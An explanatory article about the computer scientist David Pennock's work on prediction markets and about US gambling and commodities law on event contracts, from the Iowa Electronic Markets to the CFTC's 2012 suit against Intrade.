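# David Pennock on the legality and regulation of prediction markets

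## Pennock's work and the US law on betting for forecasts

David Pennock is a computer scientist at Rutgers University who designs and studies prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay according to a future event and read the prices as forecasts. He has worked on them since the early 2000s, mostly in corporate laboratories, and has publicly argued that Americans should be free to trade in them with real money. For most of that time, state gambling statutes and federal commodities law made it difficult to run an exchange that took money from the public, and a federal law on gambling payments added another obstacle after 2006. The best-known exception, a small academic market at the University of Iowa, operated under a letter from a regulator's staff.

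### Career and market design

Pennock earned a physics degree at Duke in 1993 and a doctorate in computer science at the University of Michigan in 1999. According to The Org's career profile, *David Pennock*, he worked early on at NEC and at Overture Services, a search-advertising company. He was at Yahoo from January 2004 to April 2012 and at Microsoft from May 2012 to December 2019. In January 2020 he joined Rutgers as a professor and director of DIMACS, a research center for discrete mathematics and theoretical computer science. The US government sued Intrade, the Irish exchange whose prices researchers used most, in November 2012, six months after he joined Microsoft.

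Pennock also wrote for a wider audience on a blog about "information markets", another name for prediction markets. Langford (2006) announced the blog's start on 13 October 2006 in *David Pennock starts Oddhead*.

Much of his research concerns markets with too few traders. An ordinary exchange needs a seller for every buyer, and the more specific the bets are, the less likely a match becomes. In *Prediction Markets*, a set of slides from his Microsoft years, Pennock counted 54 separate contests in a US presidential election, which gives about 18 quadrillion possible outcomes. Bookmakers, racetracks and Wall Street deal with this by running related bets as independent markets. The prices of contracts that should logically cost the same can then diverge, and traders with fast computers collect the difference. Pennock wanted a "combinatorial" market, in which a bet on one outcome automatically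 updates the price of every related one, so that the rewards go to people with relevant knowledge.

Such a market needs an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. *Computational Aspects of Prediction Markets*, by Pennock, Chen and colleagues, describes two. The economist Robin Hanson's version can lose no more than a sum its sponsor fixes in advance. Pennock's own design, the dynamic pari-mutuel market, adapts racetrack betting, where the winners divide the pool. At a track a late bet earns the same odds as an early one, so bettors have a reason to wait. In Pennock's market, the price of a share rises as people buy it. If traders hold 3 shares in outcome A and 4 in outcome B, the pool is the square root of 3² + 4², or $5. A very small purchase then costs 3/5 of a dollar per share for A and 4/5 for B. If trading stops there and B happens, each B share pays $5 divided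 by 4, or $1.25. Yahoo used the design in a game named Tech Buzz, and the award program Innovators Under 35 cited it in *David Pennock* (2005) when honoring him.

### How an event contract works

People on these markets trade what regulators call event contracts. An event contract typically pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. On Intrade, the payout was $10 or nothing, so a winner's profit was $10 minus the purchase price, according to GBH's *A Bet or a Prediction* (2012).

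Suppose a contract that pays $10 if an event happens trades at $6.50. The buyer gains $3.50 if the event happens and loses $6.50 if it does not, and the seller's gains and losses are the reverse. If the event has a 65% chance of happening, both sides break even on average, since 65% of $10 is $6.50. People therefore read the price as a probability of about 65%.

Suppose a trader thinks the true chance is 75%. The contract is then worth $7.50 to that trader, who expects an average profit of $1 from buying at $6.50. If other traders have offered 20 contracts at $6.50, 30 at $6.70 and 50 at $7.00, the trader buys them all, starting with the lowest-priced, and the latest price rises to $7.00. Someone who thinks that price is too high can push it back down by selling. Traders can also sell before the event happens. In an example from Intrade's website, a trader who buys at $6.00 and sells the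 next day at $7.50 keeps $1.50 a share.

How much people buy affects what the price means. Pennock's slides use the Kelly rule, a formula for the share of wealth a trader should bet to make that wealth grow fastest over many bets. If the trader believes the probability is p and the market price implies m, the share is (p − m)/(1 − m). A trader with $1,000 who believes the probability is 75% when the price is 65% would bet about $286, enough for 44 contracts.

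If everyone bets this way and takes the price as given, the price settles at the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If a second trader, also with $1,000, puts the chance at 55%, the average is 65%, and at $6.50 the second trader wants to sell as many contracts as the first wants to buy. If the event happens, the first trader ends up with about $1,154 and the second with $846. The first trader's opinion then carries more weight on the next question, and if the two again believe 75% and 55%, the price will be about 66.5%. Pennock noted that wealth moves between the traders just as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, shifts belief between hypotheses. The claim that such markets learn rests on this mechanism, which works only if traders gain when they are right and lose when they are wrong.

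Real traders do not all follow the Kelly rule, so a price is only an approximate probability. Somebody must also be able to verify the event and describe it completely, which Pennock called "harder than it seems". His examples of this difficulty include the disputed 2000 election and a North Korean missile.

### State gambling law and the Commodity Exchange Act

A state prosecutor may see the trade just described as a bet. According to O'Reilly's *The Legal Conundrum Facing US Prediction Markets*, every state prohibits gambling except where a statute permits it, as many do for horse racing. O'Reilly defines gambling by the house's percentage of the money bet, but some statutes define it more broadly. New York's penal law covers anyone who risks something of value on a future event outside their control in return for a promised payout, whether or not the house takes a cut. Gambling laws generally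 don't cover play-money markets, in which traders stake points or prizes instead of their own cash.

Federal law can shield a financial exchange from state gambling laws, a protection that casinos lack. The Commodity Exchange Act, the federal statute on futures and related contracts, goes back to a 1922 law on grain trading. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has enforced it since 1974. The CFTC's *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts* (2008) explained that section 12(e) of the Act generally overrides state and local gaming laws for trades on a CFTC-regulated market and for trades that the agency has formally exempted. Under this principle, called preemption, valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. States and exchanges are now litigating how far it reaches.

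This protection comes with restrictions. Futures contracts must trade on a designated contract market, an exchange that the CFTC has licensed to serve the public. Section 4c(b) of the Act also forbids options that break CFTC rules, and those rules banned most trading in commodity options away from licensed exchanges. An option is ordinarily a right to buy or sell at a set price, but the CFTC also treats an all-or-nothing contract, such as one that pays $10 if gold closes above $1,500, as a "binary option".

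It was much less clear whether the Act covered contracts on elections. Its definition of a commodity lists goods from wheat to frozen concentrated orange juice, but also includes services, rights and interests that could underlie a futures contract. In 2000 Congress added a category that includes events that are beyond the traders' control and have "a financial, commercial, or economic consequence". Elections plausibly have such consequences, though celebrity weddings mostly do not. In 2008 the CFTC was still asking the public whether it had jurisdiction over event contracts, and in 2012 the law professor Thomas Bell told GBH that markets on current events were in a gray area.

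The uncertainty put an unlicensed exchange at legal risk either way. If the Act covered its contracts, it was breaking federal law by selling them to the public, and if not, it had no federal protection against the states. Slate (2007) similarly reported that markets under the CFTC might have some immunity from gambling laws, while others could be violating them.

Prediction markets could seek a license, though this option was limited. Until 2000 an exchange had to show that a new contract was not contrary to the public interest, which included showing that it had an economic purpose. A House committee had said that contracts expected to be used almost entirely for speculation would fail the test. Congress repealed the test in 2000 and let exchanges list a contract by certifying that it complied with the law. In February 2004 the CFTC licensed HedgeStreet, which the agency now counts as the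 first prediction market to become a designated contract market.

### The laws of 2006 and 2010

In 2006 Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which President George W. Bush signed on the day that Langford announced Pennock's blog. The act forbids gambling businesses to accept credit-card payments, electronic transfers or checks for unlawful internet bets, and it directs regulators to make banks and card networks block such payments. Other federal and state laws determine which bets are unlawful. The act's definition of a bet excludes trades on CFTC-registered exchanges and contests that people enter with free points. An unlicensed election market with real stakes had no such clear protection, and its customers' banks might refuse to send it money.

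The financial reform law of 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act, changed the position of licensed exchanges too. It extended the CFTC's powers to swaps, and defined them broadly enough to cover many payments that depend on an event with a potential economic consequence. Swaps for the general public now had to trade on a designated contract market. The law also gave the CFTC a veto. According to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule that sets out the provision in full, the agency may bar an event contract as contrary to the public interest if it involves:

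- activity that is unlawful under any federal or state law
- terrorism
- assassination
- war
- gaming
- other similar activity that the CFTC identifies by rule.

The CFTC may veto a contract on war only if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. In effect, Congress had brought back part of the test it repealed in 2000, for a short list of subjects. Elections are not on the list, but "gaming" is, and Congress left the word undefined, so an official who regarded an election contract as a wager could argue that the word covered it. A license therefore still protected an exchange from state law, but no longer assured it that it could list the contracts forecasters cared about most.

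### The exception for Iowa

Economists at the University of Iowa had been taking real money on elections since before any of these changes. They ran what became the Iowa Electronic Markets to test whether traders could predict elections better than polls. They had covered elections in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Turkey by the time they planned to open the 1992 presidential market to traders across the country. The Iowa attorney general's office had assured them that they were not breaking state law, but that did not settle whether they were complying with federal law, so they wrote to the CFTC.

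CFTC staff replied with a no-action letter, saying that they would not recommend enforcement if the market ran as the professors had described. The market's purpose was academic and experimental. Four faculty members would operate it without pay, charge no commissions and do no advertising. They expected fewer than 1,000 traders, mainly students and faculty at about 20 universities. Nobody could invest more than $500, and most people put in no more than $25.

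A second letter, dated 18 June 1993, replaced the first and covered elections, economic indicators and some exchange rates. It kept the $500 limit but applied it to each market, and it capped each market at between 1,000 and 2,000 traders.

According to Pennock's slides, the Iowa markets beat political polls in 451 of 596 comparisons, so their prices were evidently useful despite the small stakes. But the small stakes limited how much any one trader could gain by correcting a price. A trader who was sure that a $1 contract selling at 65 cents should cost 75 could spend $500 on 769 contracts, for an expected profit of about $77, which would not pay for much research.

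The permission was also fragile, because the 1992 letter gave the view of one CFTC division and did not bind the Commission. The staff warned that any change in the facts might change their answer, and they took no position on state law. According to O'Reilly, at least one state threatened action over the market. Companies could not use the arrangement as a model, because its main condition was that nobody make money from running the market. Slate reported that, as of 2007, no other political prediction market in the United States had received the same deal.

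### The 2005 order against the owner of TradeSports and Intrade

Commercial election markets developed abroad instead. Brookings' *When Gambling Is Good* says a key reason Intrade set up offshore was that regulated exchanges offered no election contracts. Intrade's owner, Trade Exchange Network (TEN), ran several trading websites from Dublin, including TradeSports, and many of their customers were American. TEN matched customers' orders with one another and said it never took the other side of a bet.

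On 4 October 2005 the CFTC (2005) announced that TEN would pay a $150,000 penalty for offering illegal commodity options. The company settled as the agency filed the case. The fullest account of the terms comes from the CFTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2012), which accused TEN of later breaking them. The agency had found that from at least January 2003 to May 2005 TEN sold US customers options that they could lawfully trade only on a licensed exchange. It named six examples:

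- daily crude oil prices
- the year-end price of crude oil futures
- the year-end price of gold futures
- the euro against the dollar during the day
- the dollar against the yen
- the Federal Reserve's interest-rate announcements.

TEN agreed to stop selling such options to Americans and to show a pop-up notice whenever a US customer tried to order a prohibited contract.

All six involve a commodity, a currency or an interest rate. None involves elections or sports, the subjects for which the websites were best known. This fits the line the CFTC drew in 2008, when it called binary options on exchange rates and crude oil "unambiguously subject to CFTC regulation" and left contracts on elections as an open question. But the list was expressly non-exclusive. The CFTC had picked out the contracts that concerned it most at the time, and leaving others out did not clear them. The list also did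 not affect state gambling law, which the CFTC does not enforce.

The legal theory surprised McCluskey (2005), who wrote in *CFTC and Tradesports* that the contracts had something like an option's strike price but thought they otherwise looked more like futures. The distinction would probably not have helped TEN, since futures for the general public also had to trade on a licensed exchange.

In September 2005, shortly before the settlement became public, TEN notified the CFTC that Intrade would operate as an "exempt board of trade". That status still allowed Intrade to sell certain contracts to Americans who qualified as "eligible contract participants", mostly institutions and the very wealthy. It did not cover the ordinary traders who supplied much of Intrade's business and who kept using the site.

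## Play money, research on Intrade and the 2008 CFTC consultation

Americans who only wanted forecasts could legally get them from play-money markets. If traders forecast as well for points and small prizes as they do when they can lose their own cash, supporters of legalization can't argue that a ban on real-money markets deprives the public of information, and they need other reasons. Pennock worked on this question from about 2000, and his results were mostly favorable to play money.

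### Forecasts from web games

At NEC, Pennock, Steve Lawrence, Lee Giles and Finn Nielsen studied two web games. Players of the Hollywood Stock Exchange traded films and award nominees for "Hollywood dollars", and players of the Foresight Exchange bet on open questions in science and society. The researchers compared prices with later outcomes. According to NEC Research Institute's press release *The power of play* (2001), about one in five of the Foresight Exchange claims priced around 0.2 came true. On the Hollywood exchange, award nominees priced around H$10 won roughly twice as often as those around H$5. Pennock said in Saunders's *Shares of Julia Roberts, Closing Up Nine Points* (2001) that film prices had a 94% correlation with box-office earnings.

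Individual prices could still be far off. In February 2001, prices on the Foresight Exchange implied a 77% chance that physicists would confirm the Higgs boson by 2005 and a 50% chance of a moon base by 2025. Physicists did not find the Higgs until 2012, and there is still no moon base. Two misses are only weak evidence that the prices were inaccurate on average, but they suggest some caution about questions that take many years to settle.

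Pennock thought game markets could not replace real ones for most purposes but could be "similarly valuable" for combining information and making predictions. He believed players made an effort because they wanted to show off their knowledge. He also pointed out that people could start a game "without worrying about all the regulatory and legal hurdles" of a real market.

### The football experiment

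These studies did not show whether the same forecasts would have been better with cash at stake. A direct comparison began as a bet over wine. In 2003 the Pentagon dropped a plan for a market on events in the Middle East after an outcry in Congress. The economist Justin Wolfers had defended the use of real money in such markets. Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran a play-money site called NewsFutures, challenged Wolfers to bet that real money forecast better, as he recalls in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026). They brought in Pennock and Brian Galebach, who ran a forecasting contest. In 2004 Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers, Pennock and Galebach published the result as *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?*

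The real-money market was TradeSports, the Irish site whose owner settled with the CFTC a year later. NewsFutures gave its players free play money, and the richest players could bid it on prizes worth a few hundred dollars. The experiment covered 208 National Football League games between 4 September and 8 December 2003. For each game, the researchers took the last price on each site before noon on game day. About 100 people traded on a typical game at NewsFutures, and trades in a typical TradeSports contract totaled $7,530.

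The researchers also entered both sets of prices in Galebach's contest, against 1,947 people. For each game, a contestant scored 100 − 400q², where q was the probability the contestant had given to the losing team. A forecast of 90% earned 96 points if the favored team won and lost 224 if it didn't, while a forecast of 50% scored nothing. Contestants maximized their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believed.

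| Average over 208 games | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) | Contestants' average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the losing team (lower is better) | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.443 |
| Root mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.468 | 0.467 | 0.476 |
| Contest points per game (higher is better) | 12.410 | 12.427 | 9.323 |
| Logarithmic score (closer to zero is better) | −0.631 | −0.631 | −0.649 |

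After 14 weeks, NewsFutures ranked 11th in the contest and TradeSports 12th. By the end of the season, they ranked 6th and 8th, and Wolfers owed Servan-Schreiber a bottle of chardonnay.

A small difference between the two sites could go undetected in a sample of 208 games. To test for a difference, the researchers randomly swapped the sites' forecasts 10,000 times and counted how often the real gap was larger than the shuffled one. The real gap was well within the range expected by chance. The same test showed with more than 97% confidence that NewsFutures beat the contestants' average forecast, by about 3 points a game, so the sample was large enough to reveal a difference of roughly that size.

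Pennock and his coauthors suggested that two effects had canceled out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to do research, but it also gives rich traders more influence, whether or not they forecast well. In the Kelly example, two traders with $1,000 each estimated the probability at 75% and 55%, which produced a price of 65%. If the first had inherited $100,000, the price would be about 74.8%, almost unaffected by the second trader's estimate. On NewsFutures, traders could accumulate play money only by forecasting well.

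This weakened the simplest argument for legalization, that forecasts are accurate because traders risk their own money. On subjects the public already follows closely, play money apparently gives the same information without anyone losing real money. The paper also recommended play money for companies, which cannot reasonably ask employees to bet their own money on sales forecasts.

But football suits play money unusually well. Newspapers cover every team, and large betting markets publish free odds. The coauthors acknowledged that this coverage and these markets had already motivated much of the necessary research. They doubted that the two sites had merely copied bookmakers, because the sites' prices differed by 3.4 percentage points on average. Still, the experiment could not show how well NewsFutures would have done if nobody had been betting real money on the games. It also tells us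 little about subjects on which information costs money to obtain.

### Later evidence on stakes

Two years later, *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate for events outside sports. This result is better for supporters of legalization, who mostly wanted markets on politics and economics.

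Servan-Schreiber disagrees, though he has a commercial interest in the answer. In 2014 he launched Hypermind, a play-money market that gives everyone the same starting endowment and never replenishes it. He compared its daily prices with those of two real-money exchanges on the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's nomination and election, and Emmanuel Macron's election. Hypermind was the most accurate all four times. On average it did 16% better than PredictIt, a US exchange that caps stakes, and 17% better than Betfair, a British exchange with no cap. Four events, three of them famous surprises, are a small sample.

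A larger comparison, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Hypermind scored 0.119 over 1,141 markets. After an adjustment for the mix of topics, the crypto exchange Polymarket scored 0.155 and Kalshi, a US exchange with a CFTC license, scored 0.151. The exchanges had listed few identical questions, so Servan-Schreiber concluded only that all three were in the same range. Hypermind has paid its best traders €72,000 over the years, so his results and the football experiment show at most that traders need not risk their own money, not that they will work unpaid.

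*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compares real-money markets with larger and smaller stakes. In Kalshi's records of trading before the 2024 election, people who traded only once put 73% of their volume on Kamala Harris, which looks more like support than forecasting. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of all volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of their home zip codes. Crane and Strumpf conclude that people trading for profit set the price if they can bet enough. In the national race, the four markets without caps had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185 (lower is better). PredictIt, with an $850 limit per contract, scored 0.219, and the poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. Kalshi's contracts on individual House races attracted less than $250,000 in total and did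 worse than a poll-based model.

The national figures are less impressive than they look because they come from a single event. Trump won, so any forecaster who gave him a higher chance automatically scored better. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites figures from Clinton and Huang that rank the exchanges in the opposite order. Across more than 2,500 markets in the 2024 cycle, PredictIt did better than chance in 93%, Kalshi in 78% and Polymarket in 67%. That measure is cruder than a Brier score, and the exchanges differ in many ways besides their caps.

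Accuracy is therefore a weak reason to legalize real-money markets on sports. The evidence on political markets conflicts, and whether real money improves accuracy there may well depend on how much research a question requires.

### Pennock's projects at Yahoo and on Intrade

Pennock worked with both play-money and real-money markets. The Escapist, a magazine about games, called him the architect of Yahoo's Tech Buzz Game, in which players used play money to bet on how popular technologies would be as search terms. With Lance Fortnow and Yiling Chen, he used Intrade's real-money prices to make an online electoral map that gave probabilities for the 2008 presidential election. Masse (2008) publicized the map on Midas Oracle, a group blog about prediction markets. The three researchers did not have to run an exchange, and readers could see the forecast without placing a bet.

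Pennock also created contracts on Intrade that paid according to each search engine's share of US web searches in 2008, including Yahoo's. According to *Chris Masse's second comment to the CFTC on event markets* (2008), such forecasts would in theory have been very valuable, but the contracts attracted only "a fistful of traders" and produced no trustworthy probabilities. Masse concluded that researchers are poor at attracting traders and should leave running markets to commercial exchanges. The contracts also show that permission to bet real money does not create a market if few people want to trade.

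### Levitt's objection to a safe harbor

By then researchers had been proposing legal reforms for several years. Hahn and Tetlock thanked Pennock in the acknowledgments of *A New Approach for Regulating Information Markets* (2004), though that does not mean he endorsed their proposal. In May 2007 a group of economists, including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Thomas Schelling, asked US regulators to give prediction markets legal protection (Techdirt, *Economists Want Legal Protection For Prediction Markets*, 2007).

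The economists wanted a "safe harbor", a set of conditions under which a market would be safe from prosecution. A passage quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias lists who would qualify:

- nonprofit research institutions, including universities and think tanks
- government agencies doing similar research
- companies and other nonprofits, but only for internal markets among their own staff and contractors.

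All of these markets would have small stakes. A public, commercial exchange such as Intrade would get nothing.

Steven Levitt, the economist who co-wrote *Freakonomics*, liked prediction markets but refused to sign the letter. According to Techdirt's *Steven Levitt On The Move To Legalize Prediction Markets* (2007), he doubted that such letters achieved much, and he thought this one did not go far enough. It proposed exempting markets that were useful to society, but Levitt saw no reason to separate prediction markets from other gambling. Contracts on football games and elections do work in the same way, and the prices of both serve as forecasts.

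Knowledge Problem's blog post *Economists Seek Safe Harbor for Small Stakes Prediction Markets* conceded that there was no sharp boundary and that the law should be more permissive toward both kinds of betting. But it argued that research on prediction markets should not have to wait for a general reform of gambling law. That argument is about tactics and leaves open whether useful markets deserve special treatment in principle.

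A better reply is that forecasts benefit people who never trade. The pleasure of a bet goes mainly to the bettor, but anyone can use an election price, including voters and companies planning for a change of government. In a July 2008 letter to the CFTC, reproduced in Midas Oracle's *What InTrade CEO John Delaney told the CFTC about event markets*, Delaney wrote that Intrade had about 82,000 members but gave its prices free to millions of people. He estimated that more than 300 media businesses had used them. Delaney was arguing for his own company, but many more people do read the prices than trade, which gives lawmakers a reason to care what a market is about.

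The football experiment weakens this reply, because if play-money prices are just as accurate, the public can have the forecasts without the gambling. The argument works only for subjects on which real money makes prices more accurate, and the evidence is least settled on those subjects. Masse raised a different problem. TradeSports linked to Intrade from its front page, which brought sports bettors to the more useful markets. A law that allowed only the useful markets would cut off that source of traders.

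### The CFTC's questions and Bell's three requests

Delaney was writing in response to a formal request for comments. On 7 May 2008 the CFTC explained that its staff had received many inquiries about event contracts since 2005, and it gave the public until 7 July to answer three broad questions:

- Does the CFTC have jurisdiction over event contracts?
- If it does, should it exempt or exclude any of them?
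- How should it deal with the contracts that resemble gambling, and with the possible preemption of state gaming laws?

Congress had justified federal regulation of futures on the grounds that businesses can use them to offset risks and set prices for goods. People trade many event contracts for neither reason, so the CFTC also asked what public interest a market serves if its main product is information, and whether anyone could measure the value of that information objectively. According to *What Good Are Prediction Markets?* (Giberson, 2008), the agency asked 24 detailed questions in all. They included whether to ban contracts on assassination or terrorism, and whether to allow more markets on the terms that Iowa had received.

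Giberson reported that Pennock was "excited by the development", while Masse was more reserved and another commentator, Chris Hibbert, thought the industry would be better off if the CFTC waited. Pennock's enthusiasm makes sense because his research depended on an exchange of doubtful legality, but we can't infer from it which rules he wanted.

The law professor Tom Bell submitted a joint comment with about twenty others. Giberson (2008), in *Prediction Market Petitioners Urge CFTC to "First, Do No Harm"*, reproduced its three requests. First, the CFTC should do no harm, by offering qualifying markets protection from state law and leaving the rest free to carry on as before. Second, it should extend Iowa's no-action treatment to other academic and experimental markets that charge no commissions, including ones run by taxpaying companies. If the CFTC insisted on a cap, it should be much higher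 than $500. The signers argued that even $5,000 would be too little for serious hedging (using a contract to offset a business risk). Third, any fuller regulation should have clear limits, so that a market could escape bad rules by changing its business model. The CFTC might, for example, disclaim authority over markets open only to one firm's members.

Giberson identified only Bell and himself as signers, so the post is no evidence that Pennock joined them.

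The comment did not ask for what Intrade needed. Intrade charged for its services and wanted large public markets, and Delaney complained that academics who used its data were asking for a safe harbor only for academic sites. According to Masse, HedgeStreet, which already had a license, argued instead that elections fell within the category of events Congress had added to the law in 2000, and that licensed exchanges should be able to list them.

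Robin Hanson's comment, which Masse also published, came closest to answering Levitt. Hanson had heard that approval for a conventional futures market cost about $1 million. At that price, nobody would seek approval for a market whose forecast is worth $1,000 to society, even though a million such forecasts would together be worth $1 billion. Hanson therefore wanted a much cheaper set of rules for markets that exist to collect information. To identify them, he proposed that the CFTC at least allow any market whose sponsor pays enough to ensure that traders do not lose money on average. Such a sponsor presumably wants the forecast, and a casino could not pass the test because it makes its money from customers' losses.

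The test avoids having officials decide which topics are useful, but it would exclude exchanges that rely on fees for revenue, as Intrade did. Hanson told Masse that he would legalize gambling in general if he were king. In his proposal, he tried to find something a wary Congress might accept.

The CFTC adopted no general exemption for event contracts after the consultation, and Intrade's American customers kept trading without the protection Delaney had asked for.

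## The US action against Intrade and Pennock's response, 2012 to 2014

In 2012 the CFTC stopped a licensed exchange from listing election contracts, then sued Intrade, an unlicensed exchange where Americans were already trading them. Pennock and the economist David Rothschild were studying Intrade's prices at Microsoft's research lab in New York. They publicly objected to the lawsuit, drawing on that research.

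### The refusal of Nadex's election contracts

The licensed exchange, Nadex (formerly HedgeStreet), certified in December 2011 that a set of contracts on the 2012 federal elections complied with the law. One was on whether Democrats would win a majority in the House of Representatives. After a 90-day review, the CFTC (2012) announced on 2 April that the contracts involved gaming and were contrary to the public interest, and it used the veto power it had gained in 2010 to bar Nadex from listing them. The agency had now interpreted "gaming" to cover elections.

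The CFTC's file on the House contract, *Designated Contract Market Products* (2012), lists comments from the economist Eric Zitzewitz, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and others, but none under Pennock's name. While he and Rothschild both worked at Yahoo, they signed a letter to the agency by Abramowicz, Arrow and colleagues, but it is uncertain whether the letter was connected with the Nadex contracts.

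The Week's *Should investors be allowed to bet on the 2012 election?* quotes Paula Dwyer of Bloomberg, who thought the refusal unfair. She argued that an investor might want to hedge against a tax increase in a second Obama term, and that both Iowa and Intrade already took bets on elections. She asked why the CFTC did not bring that trade "onshore", where it could regulate it. After the refusal, a license alone would not have allowed Intrade to offer Americans its best-known contracts.

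### The complaint of 26 November 2012

The CFTC's lawsuit, however, was mostly about other contracts. In its complaint to a federal court in Washington, the CFTC made three charges against Intrade and its owner, TEN:

- From September 2007 to 25 June 2012, both companies sold Americans binary options away from a licensed exchange.
- TEN broke the 2005 order by continuing to sell such options and by failing to warn US customers which contracts were off limits.
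- Both companies knowingly filed false forms, in which Intrade certified for 2008 and 2009 that only "eligible contract participants" traded on its site.

An individual needed more than $10 million in assets to be eligible, or more than $5 million if the trade was meant to manage a risk. According to the complaint, Intrade did not ask its American customers about their wealth. CFTC staff had begun checking on TEN in December 2011, and in March 2012 the agency gave it about two weeks to correct the violations, but TEN allegedly did nothing.

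The CFTC's examples included contracts on gold closing above $1,000, the euro's exchange rate, a US recession, 75 or more bank failures and an American attack on North Korea. None was on an election. CBS News reported that it was unclear whether regulators considered every American trade on Intrade illegal, but the law professor Josh Blackman thought they did. In *Follow up on CFTC v Intrade Op Ed*, Blackman (2012) argued that the suit went beyond enforcing the 2005 settlement and that the CFTC had held for almost 20 years that it must regulate all political markets. He was right about the settlement, since two of the three charges did not depend on it. But the CFTC had asked the public in 2008 whether it had jurisdiction over event contracts at all, which suggests that its position was not settled.

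David Meister, the CFTC's enforcement director, defended the licensing rule in the announcement of the suit by saying that trading on registered exchanges lets the agency "police market activity and protect market integrity" (CFTC, 2012).

The same day, Intrade told American customers to close their positions by 23 December, after which it would close them itself at what it considered fair value, according to Fox Business' *Intrade Tells U.S. Customers to Empty Accounts After CFTC Suit*. No court had ordered this. *Intrade shutdown cftc us december 2012* (2012) reported that the company also promised a new kind of exchange that people everywhere, including in the United States, could use legally.

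### The argument in HuffPost

HuffPost's *Government Goes After Prediction Markets and Research*, the response that carries Pennock's name, credits him as a contributor in its closing note. Rothschild wrote the article, since the writer mentions a paper that "David Pennock and I" had presented in October, and that paper, *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets* (Rothschild and Pennock, 2012), has only two authors. Pennock presumably agreed with the article's general argument, but it is unclear which sentences were his.

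Rothschild repeatedly called the CFTC's action a "ruling" that would bar Americans from Intrade. It was a complaint that a court had yet to consider, and Intrade itself closed the accounts. The result was the same for American traders, but the word "ruling" made allegations sound like a decision.

He first argued that markets are faster than polls. Polls take days to register a debate or a speech, while prices move within minutes, and prices had moved by a historic amount after the first presidential debate of 2012. That is true, but a fast price helps only if it moves to roughly the right place, and he offered no test of this in the article. Intrade also failed when speed mattered most. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined every trade in Intrade's presidential market and found that its prices stayed remarkably stable for several hours on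 Election Day while Betfair's moved sharply.

Rothschild also argued that markets are especially useful when information is scattered, as it is early in a campaign. He had used market prices to forecast Senate races months before any poll-based forecaster did. This is a better argument for Intrade in particular, because Betfair covered fewer American political questions and did not accept American customers, who probably knew the most about these races.

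A comparison with Wall Street followed. Intrade had matched about eight million $10 contracts on Obama or Romney, while $25.5 trillion of credit default swaps (contracts that pay if a borrower defaults) were open at the end of 2010. That is more than 300,000 times as much, although the Intrade figure covers several years of trades and the swaps figure covers contracts open on a single day. Rothschild added that Intrade defined its contracts carefully, down to what would happen if a candidate died. *Death of Prediction Market* (Sethi, 2012) made a similar comparison with larger markets.

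Intrade was too small to have caused a financial crisis, but neither its size nor clear contract rules show that customers' deposits were safe. Sethi had warned that the deposits might not be fully insured and that traders would have little legal recourse if an Irish banking collapse wiped out the deposits.

The article's claim that researchers would lose out is convincing, but Rothschild himself qualified it. His forecasts combined several markets, which he said protected them from the loss of any one. His February 2012 forecast also correctly predicted 50 of 51 Electoral College contests without using market prices.

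Pennock gave no evidence that the suit was "a win for entrenched financial and gambling interests". Some of Intrade's competitors may have benefited, but that doesn't mean the CFTC acted on their behalf. In April it had refused the same kind of business to Nadex, a licensed financial exchange.

Most importantly, the article did not answer the charges or mention the 2005 order, the gold and currency contracts or the allegedly false forms. Rothschild could have cited the Nadex decision to argue that the CFTC had left election markets no legal route, but that would not have excused selling gold options to the public, for which a licensed route existed.

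In July 2015 Judge Royce Lamberth ruled for the CFTC on the first two charges. Powell (2015) reports in *Event Prediction Contracts Were ‘Commodity Options’ Within CFTC Jurisdiction* that Lamberth rejected the companies' narrow definition of an option and held that contracts on the weather and on economic figures were also commodity options. Intrade evidently knew how to comply, because it had blocked Americans from 443 contracts, but it left more than 2,000 prohibited ones open to them.

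Other users and scholars disagreed about the suit. Thomas Bell told GBH that putting money behind a claim is a form of speech that encourages honesty. Jason Ruspini, a hedge fund executive who had traded on Intrade, welcomed the suit because "without regulation, there's no accountability". He suspected that some users were trying to manipulate prices.

### How many customers were American

The article warned that Intrade might close, since the CFTC had noted that "up to 40 percent" of its users were in the United States. That figure is hard to reconcile with the company's own. In the July 2008 letter that Midas Oracle published, Delaney described Intrade's members as "predominantly resident in the United States" and put the American share of site traffic at 78% for the first half of that year. *Death at the Summit* (2013) puts the American share of the user base at 75%.

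These figures may cover different groups of people. Traffic includes readers who never trade, membership includes dormant accounts, and 2008 was an election year with an unusually large American audience. The American share could also have fallen by 2012, when 55,848 users logged in. But the same group cannot have been both 40% American and "predominantly" American at the same time. If the higher figures were more accurate, Rothschild understated the danger to Intrade.

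### Intrade's closure and customers' money

Intrade stopped trading on 10 March 2013. It settled every open contract at what it considered fair market value and told members it could not pay them until it had finished investigating, according to The Irish Times' *Intrade ceases trading activity*. At the end of 2011, it held $5.7 million of members' money.

The Economist reported in *Flagship prediction market faces insolvency* that an audit had revealed suspicious payments of $2.6 million in 2010 and 2011 to Delaney, who died on Everest in May 2011. Intrade needed $700,000 immediately to avoid liquidation and was asking customers to accept half their money for the time being. The magazine concluded that the regulators "appear to have been vindicated".

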